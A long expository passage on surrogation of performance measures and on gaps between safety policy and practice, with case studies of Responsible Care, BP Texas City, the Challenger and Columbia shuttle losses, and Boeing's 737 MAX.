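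Even a good result leaves some doubt about what people believe, because a player who spent ten games concentrating on the material count might continue for a while out of habit. Researchers could check this by waiting a few weeks before the last phase, or by asking players how well the count predicts the winner and paying them for accurate answers.

A similar test is possible in a workplace, although it is harder to ensure that participants have nothing at stake in their answers. A researcher could ask hospital managers, in confidence, which of two emergency departments is better. One sees 97 percent of patients within four hours but has a high death rate for its mix of patients, while the other sees 90 percent in time and has a low death rate. A manager who only games the four-hour target would choose the second department for her own mother, while one who has come to treat the target as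 the aim might call the first department better and be surprised by the question.

Existing records can also help show whether people have mistaken the measure for the aim. People who destroy files, keep a second set of figures or warn each other about inspections know that the measure no longer reflects the aim. The absence of such evidence does not establish surrogation, since someone can deliberately neglect difficult clients to improve the figures without falsifying anything.

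### What makes people look past the measure

Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that managers who took part in choosing the strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no detectable effect, which the researchers had not expected. This suggests that surrogation does not come only from thinking too little about the aim. Perhaps people who choose a strategy feel committed to it, or remember the reasons for their choice when they later look at the measure. Either way, a meeting at which executives explain the company's strategy and invite discussion may do little to reduce surrogation.

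Letting managers change their measures can also make them less likely to treat a measure as the aim. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) describes an experiment on new-product investment that varied whether managers could adapt their measures and how quickly the business environment changed. Flexible measures significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was more dynamic and choosing one investment meant giving up another. In an example from UNSW BusinessThink, a car company measures innovation by counting the new features in each model. If customers start to care more about after-sales service, managers who can add a measure for it have to ask what the company means by innovation. However, a manager who wants to game the system can use the same freedom to choose an easier measure.

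Research on written explanations suggests that what people are asked to justify also matters. *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making* (He, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 82 part-time accounting students in China estimated a company's profit and recommended how much of $2 million to invest in it. Some saw the company's past results in dollars and others saw the same results in millions of dollars, though the choice of unit should have made no difference. Half had to justify the process they had used, and half had to justify how their decision would help the parent company maximize its profits.

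Students who justified their process recommended about $1.40 million when the results were in dollars and $1.17 million when they were in millions, so the larger-looking numbers seem to have influenced them. Those who justified their decision by the company's objective recommended $1.21 million and $1.28 million, not a significant difference, and referred less often to past financial results. He and colleagues did not measure surrogation, and their main results were significant only in one-sided tests. But the experiment suggests that asking employees to explain how they followed a procedure could keep their attention on the most prominent figures.

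### From the laboratory to working organizations

Most of these findings come from short tasks in which people had little at stake. Akinyele's participants were online workers playing the role of a plant manager, and the students in He and colleagues' study averaged under two years of full-time work. Bentley's chess players had expertise, which makes their bias more striking, but a chess game has a clear winner, while a manager with an intangible goal may never get a result that shows the measure was wrong.

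Such experiments could underestimate surrogation in organizations, where employees may see the same measure every week for years and work with colleagues who take it for granted. They could also overestimate it, because participants read about an imaginary company's strategy in a single paragraph and have no reason to care about it, whereas a nurse sees patients every day and can notice when a good score accompanies bad care.

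Field evidence is less direct. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes two case studies of medical device companies with competing targets for cost, quality and service. At one company, formal events opened with the mission of improving patients' lives, and staff watched videos of people who had received its products. Managers there described defects as dangers to sick people and lower costs as a way to reach patients who could not afford the products. These interviews suggest that the managers remembered what the targets were for, but managers who had come to treat the targets as the aim might sincerely say the same things. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see what managers chose when a target conflicted with a patient's interests.

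At the other company, managers felt little connection to the corporate mission. They feared that the company would move production to a cheaper region, so they treated the targets as a way to keep their site competitive and protect local jobs, rather than as aims in themselves.

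## Safety programs that exist on paper but not in practice

Unlike targets and bonuses, a formal policy may change very little about what employees do, especially if the organization adopted it mainly to satisfy outsiders. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why such policies are common. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a company needs whether or not anyone enforces it. Without the signs, the company could face charges of negligence, and the authorities could even close the building. Companies set up safety departments and write safety rules under the same pressure. Courts, regulators and insurers expect to see them, but often cannot tell how much safer they make the work.

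### Why organizations keep policies apart from daily work

Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal rules and departments to coordinate work, as earlier theories held, and also because society regards them as proper. An organization that conforms gains legitimacy, which brings it money and protects it from criticism, even if the rules don't make it more efficient.

Conforming also causes problems, because general rules often fit particular situations badly and different outsiders may demand incompatible things. An organization could refuse to conform, but it would lose support. It could admit that its rules don't work, or promise to reform them, but either would discredit the rules it has now. Meyer and Rowan thought that organizations usually choose decoupling instead, which means keeping the official structure while letting employees do the work as circumstances require.

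Several habits allow the gap between written programs and actual practice to persist. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not look at it closely. They describe goals as activities, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", and they avoid collecting data on results. Inspections become ceremonies, because a serious inspection implies that employees may not be doing their jobs. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also accept credentials at face value, since this is easier than checking the work.

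Meyer and Rowan did not consider this decoupling dishonest. They wrote that the resulting good faith is "in no way fraudulent", because committed employees often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective overall. Their theory grew out of research on schools, where a principal who never inspects lessons may still employ excellent teachers. The theory is less reassuring in a refinery, where one crew's informal adjustment can disable a safeguard that another crew relies on.

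Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find the product hard to judge. An employer, for example, can't inspect a high school education as easily as a customer can inspect a car. Safety is only partly visible, because people notice an explosion but can't see that the chance of one has doubled.

### Policies that nobody follows and policies that do not work

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, employees carry out the policy faithfully, but the policy does not produce the intended result. Bromley and Powell argue that growing demands for accountability push organizations to do what their policies require, which makes means–ends decoupling more common.

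If a chemical company requires a permit before anyone welds near flammable material, an inspector can check whether welders get permits by visiting unannounced and asking to see them. She can't tell whether the permits prevent fires unless she knows how many fires would have happened without them.

Serious fires are too rare for the company to learn quickly from them whether the permits work. Suppose it has ten plants, each of which would have a 1 percent chance of a serious fire in any year without permits. If the permits did nothing, the company would still have a 37 percent chance of going ten years without a serious fire. If they halved the risk, the chance would be 61 percent. A decade without a serious fire is weak evidence that the permits work, though managers may well treat it as proof.

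Means–ends decoupling also involves no secret that someone could expose. A retired doctor could report that the waiting lists at the Phoenix veterans' hospital were false, but the chemical company's permits are genuine, the welders believe in them and an auditor would approve the records. If a fire occurs, managers may conclude that they need stricter permits, which would take more time without reducing the risk.

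### Share buybacks that companies announced but did not make

Researchers can measure the gap between policy and practice when a policy includes a number. Westphal and Zajac (2001) did this with corporate share buyback plans in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*. A buyback returns cash to shareholders, and stock prices usually rise when a company announces one. But a plan specifies how many shares the company may buy without setting a date, so executives can announce a plan without spending the cash.

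Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. Each year, companies bought back on average about 9 percent of the shares their plans still allowed.

They expected more decoupling where the chief executive had power over the board. Their index of power combined four things:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
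- what share of the board had joined after the chief executive took office
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned

Companies with powerful chief executives completed less of their announced buybacks. So did companies whose directors also sat on the boards of firms that had left buybacks unfinished, which suggests that the directors learned there that an announcement was enough. Companies that had neglected earlier plans to tie executives' pay to long-term performance also bought back fewer shares, so announcing plans without carrying them out may become a habit.

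The effect of power was statistically significant but small. In the main model, a typical difference in power between chief executives was associated with a drop of about 0.4 percentage points in the shares bought per year, from the average of 9 percent. Companies may also have had good reasons not to buy, such as a price war or a lawsuit. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events should be roughly random and so could not explain the pattern.

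Symbolic policies can do harm by taking the place of real ones. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, followed more than 400 corporations over ten years and found that investors responded well to long-term incentive plans even when companies did not use them. The plans also made other reforms of corporate governance less likely. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that early adopters were more likely to intend to use the plans, while later adopters may have wanted mainly to look legitimate. If safety codes spread the same way, the last companies to sign deserve the most scrutiny.

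### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

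The Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care code in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, worker safety and emergency planning. It specified procedures but let companies choose their own targets. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies also assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

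King and Lenox tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the program, perhaps because membership gave them some protection from criticism and lawsuits. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers. This second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance in a stricter analysis of changes within each firm or plant. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so that analysis had little data on the effects of changing membership. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions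 more accurately. The safest conclusion is that they found no sign that the program helped its members reduce pollution.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during these years, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that would have happened anyway. The program seems to have added little, but this is visible only when members are compared with nonmembers.

Later research found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. After adjusting statistically for firms' choice of whether to join, it found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), however, examined 2,963 plants over the same period and found that membership made accidents less likely.

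One possible reason is that companies bear more of the harm from accidents than from routine emissions. An explosion can destroy the owner's plant and kill its workers, whereas much of the harm from emissions falls on people living nearby. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the industry's annual losses from accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion. Companies therefore had their own reasons to use the code's advice on preventing accidents. If so, the same program was largely symbolic for pollution but real for safety, and a researcher who checked only pollution or only safety would have misjudged the program.

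The program may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry began regulating itself. A drop in the number of accidents would not by itself explain this, because the finding is about the harm each accident did to other firms. Outsiders may have learned to tell careful companies from careless ones, or the program may simply have reassured them.

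### When self-regulation is more than symbolic

In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They examined American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to regulating themselves under a federal policy that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

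Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible, because a company that promises reform under threat may only want the threat to go away, while regular inspection gives a willing company a reason to keep its promise. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to follow through.

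These findings make Responsible Care's weak results on pollution unsurprising, since the program lacked outside inspection in its early years and attracted dirtier firms. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the criticism by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the program. Third-party verification mainly addresses policy–practice decoupling. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its management system without knowing whether the system reduces accidents.

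### Safety work and the safety of work

The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan made a similar distinction in 2019 between "safety work" and the "safety of work". Safety work is what an organization does in the name of safety, such as audits, training sessions and risk assessments. The safety of work is how well the organization protects people from harm at work.

Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds. Social safety consists of meetings and messages that express commitment to safety. Demonstrated safety produces evidence for regulators, clients and other outsiders. Administrative safety consists of rules and procedures. Physical safety changes the workplace, for example by putting a guard on a saw. Physical safety acts on the hazard directly, while the others help only if they lead someone to change the workplace or work differently.

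Rae and Provan argue that safety work can continue for years without evidence that it prevents injuries, because it also meets other needs. A risk assessment can win a contract and reassure a manager even if nobody on the site reads it. Dropping it is risky because people would ask why the company had stopped after the next accident. Rae and Provan offer a way to classify safety activities but have not measured how many are useless. Some paperwork clearly helps, such as a record showing an electrician which cables are live.

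Emergency plans can be a form of demonstrated safety. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for nuclear war, reactor accidents and large oil spills. He called many of them "fantasy documents" because planners used them to promise control over events they had little experience managing. To make these plans believable, planners compared unfamiliar disasters with familiar ones, for example by treating evacuating cities in a nuclear war like evacuating a region before a hurricane. Clarke did not think most planners were lying. The plans persuaded the public, regulators and often the planners themselves that an organization could handle the danger, so it could continue a risky activity.

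One of Clarke's cases was the oil companies' plan for Prince William Sound in Alaska, which called for equipment to reach a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was not ready and took more than twelve hours to arrive. A realistic drill could have revealed that problem. But even a well-rehearsed crew could have recovered only part of such a large spill, less than the companies had promised in the plan.

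### Low injury rates at BP Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower while restarting a processing unit. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, described a clear case of policy–practice decoupling in its 2007 report. The refinery's procedures required staff to test the unit's alarms and instruments before a startup. Technicians had begun the tests when a supervisor told them there was no time to finish. The supervisor then initialed the form as if the checks were complete. The board found that employees at the refinery often signed off on safety requirements they had not met.

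BP's use of injury rates is closer to means–ends decoupling. The company tracked injuries and made real efforts to reduce them. But most recorded injuries in a refinery come from everyday accidents such as falls, cuts and strains. Specialists call the prevention of these accidents personal safety. Process safety, the prevention of explosions and toxic leaks, depends on different work, such as maintaining equipment, testing alarms and designing safe vents.

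Suppose a refinery has 15 recorded injuries a year and a 2 percent annual chance of a major explosion. Its managers install better flooring, which reduces injuries to ten a year, and postpone maintenance, which raises the chance of an explosion to 4 percent. The injury rate has fallen by a third, but the risk of a disaster has doubled. On average, 24 years out of 25 will still pass without an explosion, so the higher risk will usually go unnoticed.

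BP commissioned an independent panel, led by the former secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had made significant progress on personal safety but had mistaken its falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. This looks like surrogation, since executives treated a measure of personal safety as a measure of safety overall.

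The low injury rate at Texas City misled senior executives more than it misled local staff. Three workers died in accidents at the refinery in 2004, and an internal safety plan for 2005 warned that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months. The misleading injury rate was only one cause of the disaster. Years of cost cutting had also left equipment in poor condition, and similar cost pressures affected safety engineering at NASA and Boeing.

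The Baker panel found weaknesses in process safety at all five BP refineries it examined, although only one had suffered a disastrous explosion. This makes it more likely that the problems came from how BP managed safety, but it also shows that a refinery can operate for years with serious weaknesses and no catastrophe.

### How symbolic commitments can become real

A gap between policy and practice can arise without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews. They found that practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons, even among firms under identical pressure. Where local managers responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned. A company with an unplanned gap may be able to close it once someone points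 it out.

In 2013, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended what they called "aspirational talk", arguing that a company's statements about social responsibility can help bring about the conduct they describe, even if the company does not yet live up to them. A published promise, such as a chemical company's pollution code or an AI company's frontier safety framework, gives employees and critics words to quote when the company falls short. If companies could announce only what they had already achieved, they might aim lower. The argument is theoretical, so it shows that talk could lead to action but not how often it does.

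András Tilcsik's 2010 study describes a policy that was adopted for appearances and later put into practice. Leaders of a government agency in a post-communist country formally adopted a rule-based budgeting system because outsiders expected it, but they disliked the system and went on dividing the money at their own discretion. To keep up appearances, they needed people who could produce the official documents, so they hired younger staff trained in the new methods. Many of these recruits believed in the system, and as they grew in number and gained authority, the agency began to use it.

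Closing the gap between policy and practice can be painful. For a study published in the same year, Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. The school had long had official standards of accountability, but teachers ran their classrooms largely as they chose until a new principal began to enforce the standards. Teachers lost routines they had relied on, no longer knew what others expected of them, and fought the changes. Informal routines often contain knowledge that the official policy lacks, so their resistance was not simply self-interest. For example, suddenly enforcing an outdated safety manual could make a plant more dangerous.

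Tilcsik and Hallett each chose to study one organization where the gap between policy and practice closed. In Westphal and Zajac's much larger samples, however, companies that had neglected one plan were more likely to neglect the next. The difference may depend on who holds power. In Tilcsik's agency, people who believed in the policy rose to positions where they could carry it out. In many of the companies that announced buybacks, the chief executive had reasons to keep the cash and a board too weak to object.

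## How schedule and cost displaced safety engineering at NASA and Boeing

Unlike the Texas City supervisor who initialed unfinished checks, NASA's managers held the reviews their rules required before they launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed and let hot gas escape. Engineers had known about problems with those seals for years.

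### How damaged seals became an accepted risk

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, ran around each joint to keep the burning gas inside, the second as a backup for the first. The designers did not expect hot gas to reach either ring.

Cost mattered from the beginning. In 1973 NASA's evaluators ranked Morton Thiokol last of four bidders on design, but the agency gave the company the contract because its costs were much lower. In a 1977 pressure test, the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of together, which loosened the rings just when they needed to seal. Leon Ray of the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the gap would cause serious trouble, and NASA kept the joint but used larger rings and thicker shims to tighten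 the fit.

The Rogers Commission reconstructed what happened after the shuttle began flying in 1981.

| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring, the first such damage in flight | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened | Reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule requiring one |
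| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints on one flight | Accepted the possibility of more erosion on later flights |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past the first ring and heat reached a backup ring | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed, and its backup eroded too | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

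Managers usually had a calculation or a test to justify going ahead. In 1984, for example, Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5 percent. But the calculation assumed that the first ring would seal. In April 1985, a first ring failed to seal and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. Managers blamed an inadequate pre-launch leak test, raised the test pressure and kept flying.

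The leak test was part of the problem. Technicians forced air into the joint to check that the rings sealed. Higher pressure made the check more reliable but also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and jets of hot gas could then pass through. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after NASA doubled the test pressure, and to 88 percent after it doubled the pressure again. Thiokol and NASA knew the test could cause erosion, but they wanted to be sure each joint had passed.

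Marshall's system for tracking unsolved problems also failed, and clearing the list came to take precedence over the repairs it was meant to track. A launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until engineers had fixed a problem or shown that it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived the O-ring constraint for six launches in a row. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, proposed closing the O-ring problem although he was still working on a repair. He told the Rogers Commission that he did it because someone had asked him to. Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it the final reviews did not list the O-rings as an open problem.

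### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In their tests, a ring kept contact with a moving plate at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F, the ring still had not regained contact when they ended the test after ten minutes. In flight, a ring had a fraction of a second to seal. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching unless the rings were at least 53°F, because no shuttle had flown with colder ones.

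NASA's managers objected to Thiokol's advice not to launch. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints and had flown 24 times without one. He also remarked that night that a temperature limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" at Thiokol's reasoning but would not recommend launching against its advice.

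Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol recommended launching.

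Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready to fly. That night, he said, he and his colleagues felt they had to prove that the motor would not work, and they couldn't.

Engineers can rarely prove that a launch is unsafe. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of the six joints between booster segments held. The engineers could show only that cold made a failure more likely. That is a good reason to wait if the people who want to launch must show that it is safe, but it is not enough when engineers have to prove the danger.

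Their evidence was also stronger than they realized. The participants had compared only flights with damaged seals, so damage seemed to occur at any temperature. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. Seals showed signs of heat damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300.

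All four cold flights came after NASA raised the leak-test pressure, so they should be compared only with warm flights at the higher pressure. The commission's figures show 15 flights at that pressure in these joints, with damage on all four cold flights and 2 of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, that result would occur by chance about once in 90 times, so the evidence still favored waiting.

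No safety engineer took part in the call, and the commission found that nobody had thought to invite one. Afterwards, Mulloy and his superior phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program. They told him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering parts of the boosters, but did not mention the dispute about the O-rings. NASA had a launch rule about recovery weather but none about cold joints, and Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled.

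### Why Vaughan rejected the idea of a knowing gamble

*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, summarizes the commission's case that managers failed to prevent "a predictable accident". Many people concluded that these managers had knowingly risked lives to stay on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan first suspected something similar but rejected the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that the accepted standard of safety had changed over time. She called this the normalization of deviance.

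Vaughan described a sequence that recurred as the O-ring problem developed:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as damage that the design did not allow for.
2. They officially acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence, often with new tests and calculations.
4. They concluded that the damage was tolerable, and managers formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew.

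Each safe return made it easier to approve the next shuttle launch. Engineers judged new damage against what earlier flights had survived, although the original design allowed no damage. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, because people took each safe flight as a reason to worry less about the next. But 24 safe flights, like a chemical company's ten years without a serious fire, were weak evidence that the risk was low.

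Vaughan thought two features of the organization kept this process going. One was the "culture of production", in which staff took cost and schedule pressure for granted. The other was "structural secrecy", the loss of information as it passed between specialists and up the hierarchy. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis named cold as a factor in seal damage. By the time it reached NASA's top-level review, managers had reduced it to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

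NASA's shuttle program was under severe schedule pressure. NASA originally planned up to 60 launches a year, according to the GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, and still planned 24 before the Challenger accident. It flew nine missions in 1985, and the Rogers Commission found that even this strained its resources. NASA's two flight simulators could train crews for no more than 12 to 15 flights a year. Many contract employees at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious liquid oxygen incident minutes before a planned launch in January 1986. In recommendations reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, the commission attributed the "relentless pressure" to the country's reliance on the shuttle as its main launcher.

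Vaughan argues that schedule pressure affected what seemed reasonable to NASA managers. They thought it excessive to ground every shuttle to redesign one joint, and responsible to repair the joint gradually between flights. They could therefore keep flying without ever deciding that the schedule mattered more than the crew.

Several facts support her. The managers would delay a launch when a rule required it, and they had postponed this one the previous day because of crosswinds. A disaster would also disrupt the schedule far more than a day's delay. And the engineers who opposed the launch had accepted some of the same risks. Boisjoly testified that tests of the seal's first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

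Normalization fits the decisions of 1984 better than those of late 1985, when several engineers no longer regarded the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned a Thiokol vice president in writing that a joint failure could cost lives. In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that the team working on a repair was constantly delayed. He had come to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, but he admitted to the Rogers Commission that he had not told the right people. By imposing a launch constraint, Marshall had also officially recognized that the problem was serious. From then on, managers were overriding a warning, even if they followed an approved procedure.

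The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put less weight on poor communication than the Rogers Commission had. It found that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, including NASA headquarters, and that the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions. It also found that managers had put schedules and costs ahead of flight safety. These findings are compatible, since schedule pressure can make a weak technical argument easier to accept. The committee admitted that Congress had added to the pressure by pushing for a reliable schedule and competitive prices.

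### Columbia and the February 2004 deadline

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit its left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

NASA's original requirements allowed no debris from the tank to strike the shuttle, but foam came off on most flights. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, staff came to treat the damage as maintenance to do between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam struck a booster. Managers ordered a study but did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before the next launch. Two more shuttles flew before the study was due. The second was Columbia, which was lost after foam from the same part of the tank struck its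 wing.

The International Space Station had gone far over budget, and NASA had promised that by February 19, 2004, it would launch the section that completed the core American part of the station. Headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that this deadline had influenced how managers handled the foam strike in October 2002. Classifying the strike as an anomaly could have delayed the flights needed to build the station.

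The burden of proof again fell on the worried engineers. While Columbia was in orbit, they tried to get photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers wanted to know whether there was a firm requirement for the pictures, but without them the engineers could not show that the damage was serious. The pictures were never taken, and contractors instead analyzed the damage using a model based on much smaller pieces of debris.

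The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave organizational causes as much weight as the physical cause, according to its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's list of organizational causes, which includes scarce resources, schedule pressure and the habit of treating the shuttle as "operational rather than developmental". The Rogers Commission had criticized the same habit in 1986. NASA had redesigned the booster joint and created a new safety office after Challenger, but its safety staff still got much of their funding from the programs they were supposed to check. The board recommended an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and waivers.

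The board's report drew explicit parallels with Challenger, but *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes the comparison, which weakens the report as support for her theory. The foam's history is better evidence because it shows a similar change in a different component. Foam loss was at first forbidden but came to be treated as a routine repair issue.

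### How Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design goal

In 2011 Boeing was in danger of losing a major customer, American Airlines, to Airbus, which had launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new airplane. It called the result the 737 MAX.

One goal of Boeing's 737 MAX program was to let pilots who already flew the 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money. In its 2020 report on the MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described Boeing's promise to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training. The promise is unusually clear evidence of an operative goal because Boeing would lose money if it failed to meet the goal.

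The new engines sat farther forward than the old ones and could push the nose up in some maneuvers. To make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. The first version was for rare high-speed maneuvers and acted only if two different kinds of sensor agreed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The airplane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but this version relied on only one at a time, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

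The House committee found that the training goal affected how Boeing described the software. In 2013 employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring more certification work and training, so they proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic. Boeing later persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA staff who agreed did not know how powerful the software had become.

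False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, and 346 people died. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, as NASA had kept flying the shuttle while it worked on the O-rings.

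American law allowed the FAA to delegate much of its checking to Boeing employees. They represented the FAA when they reviewed a design, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. The House committee found that some of these employees knew about important problems and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure. Delegation gave Boeing more influence over the people who were supposed to question the results of its goal of avoiding simulator training, though it did not create that goal.

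### The expert panel and the door plug

After the crashes, Congress required an independent panel to review safety culture at Boeing and other manufacturers with delegated authority. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers understood the company's safety culture differently from its other employees. Many employees did not know which of several channels to use to report a concern. Boeing had reorganized the management of its delegated staff to protect them from interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate.

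On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff. A door plug fills the opening for an exit the airline does not need. Several people had minor injuries, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that a contractor could repair damaged rivets nearby, and the airplane left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place.

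In its 2025 final report, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its procedure for removing parts. The workers should have recorded that they had opened the door plug, which would have prompted an inspection after it was closed, but no one did. The board also criticized the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated violations of the procedure.

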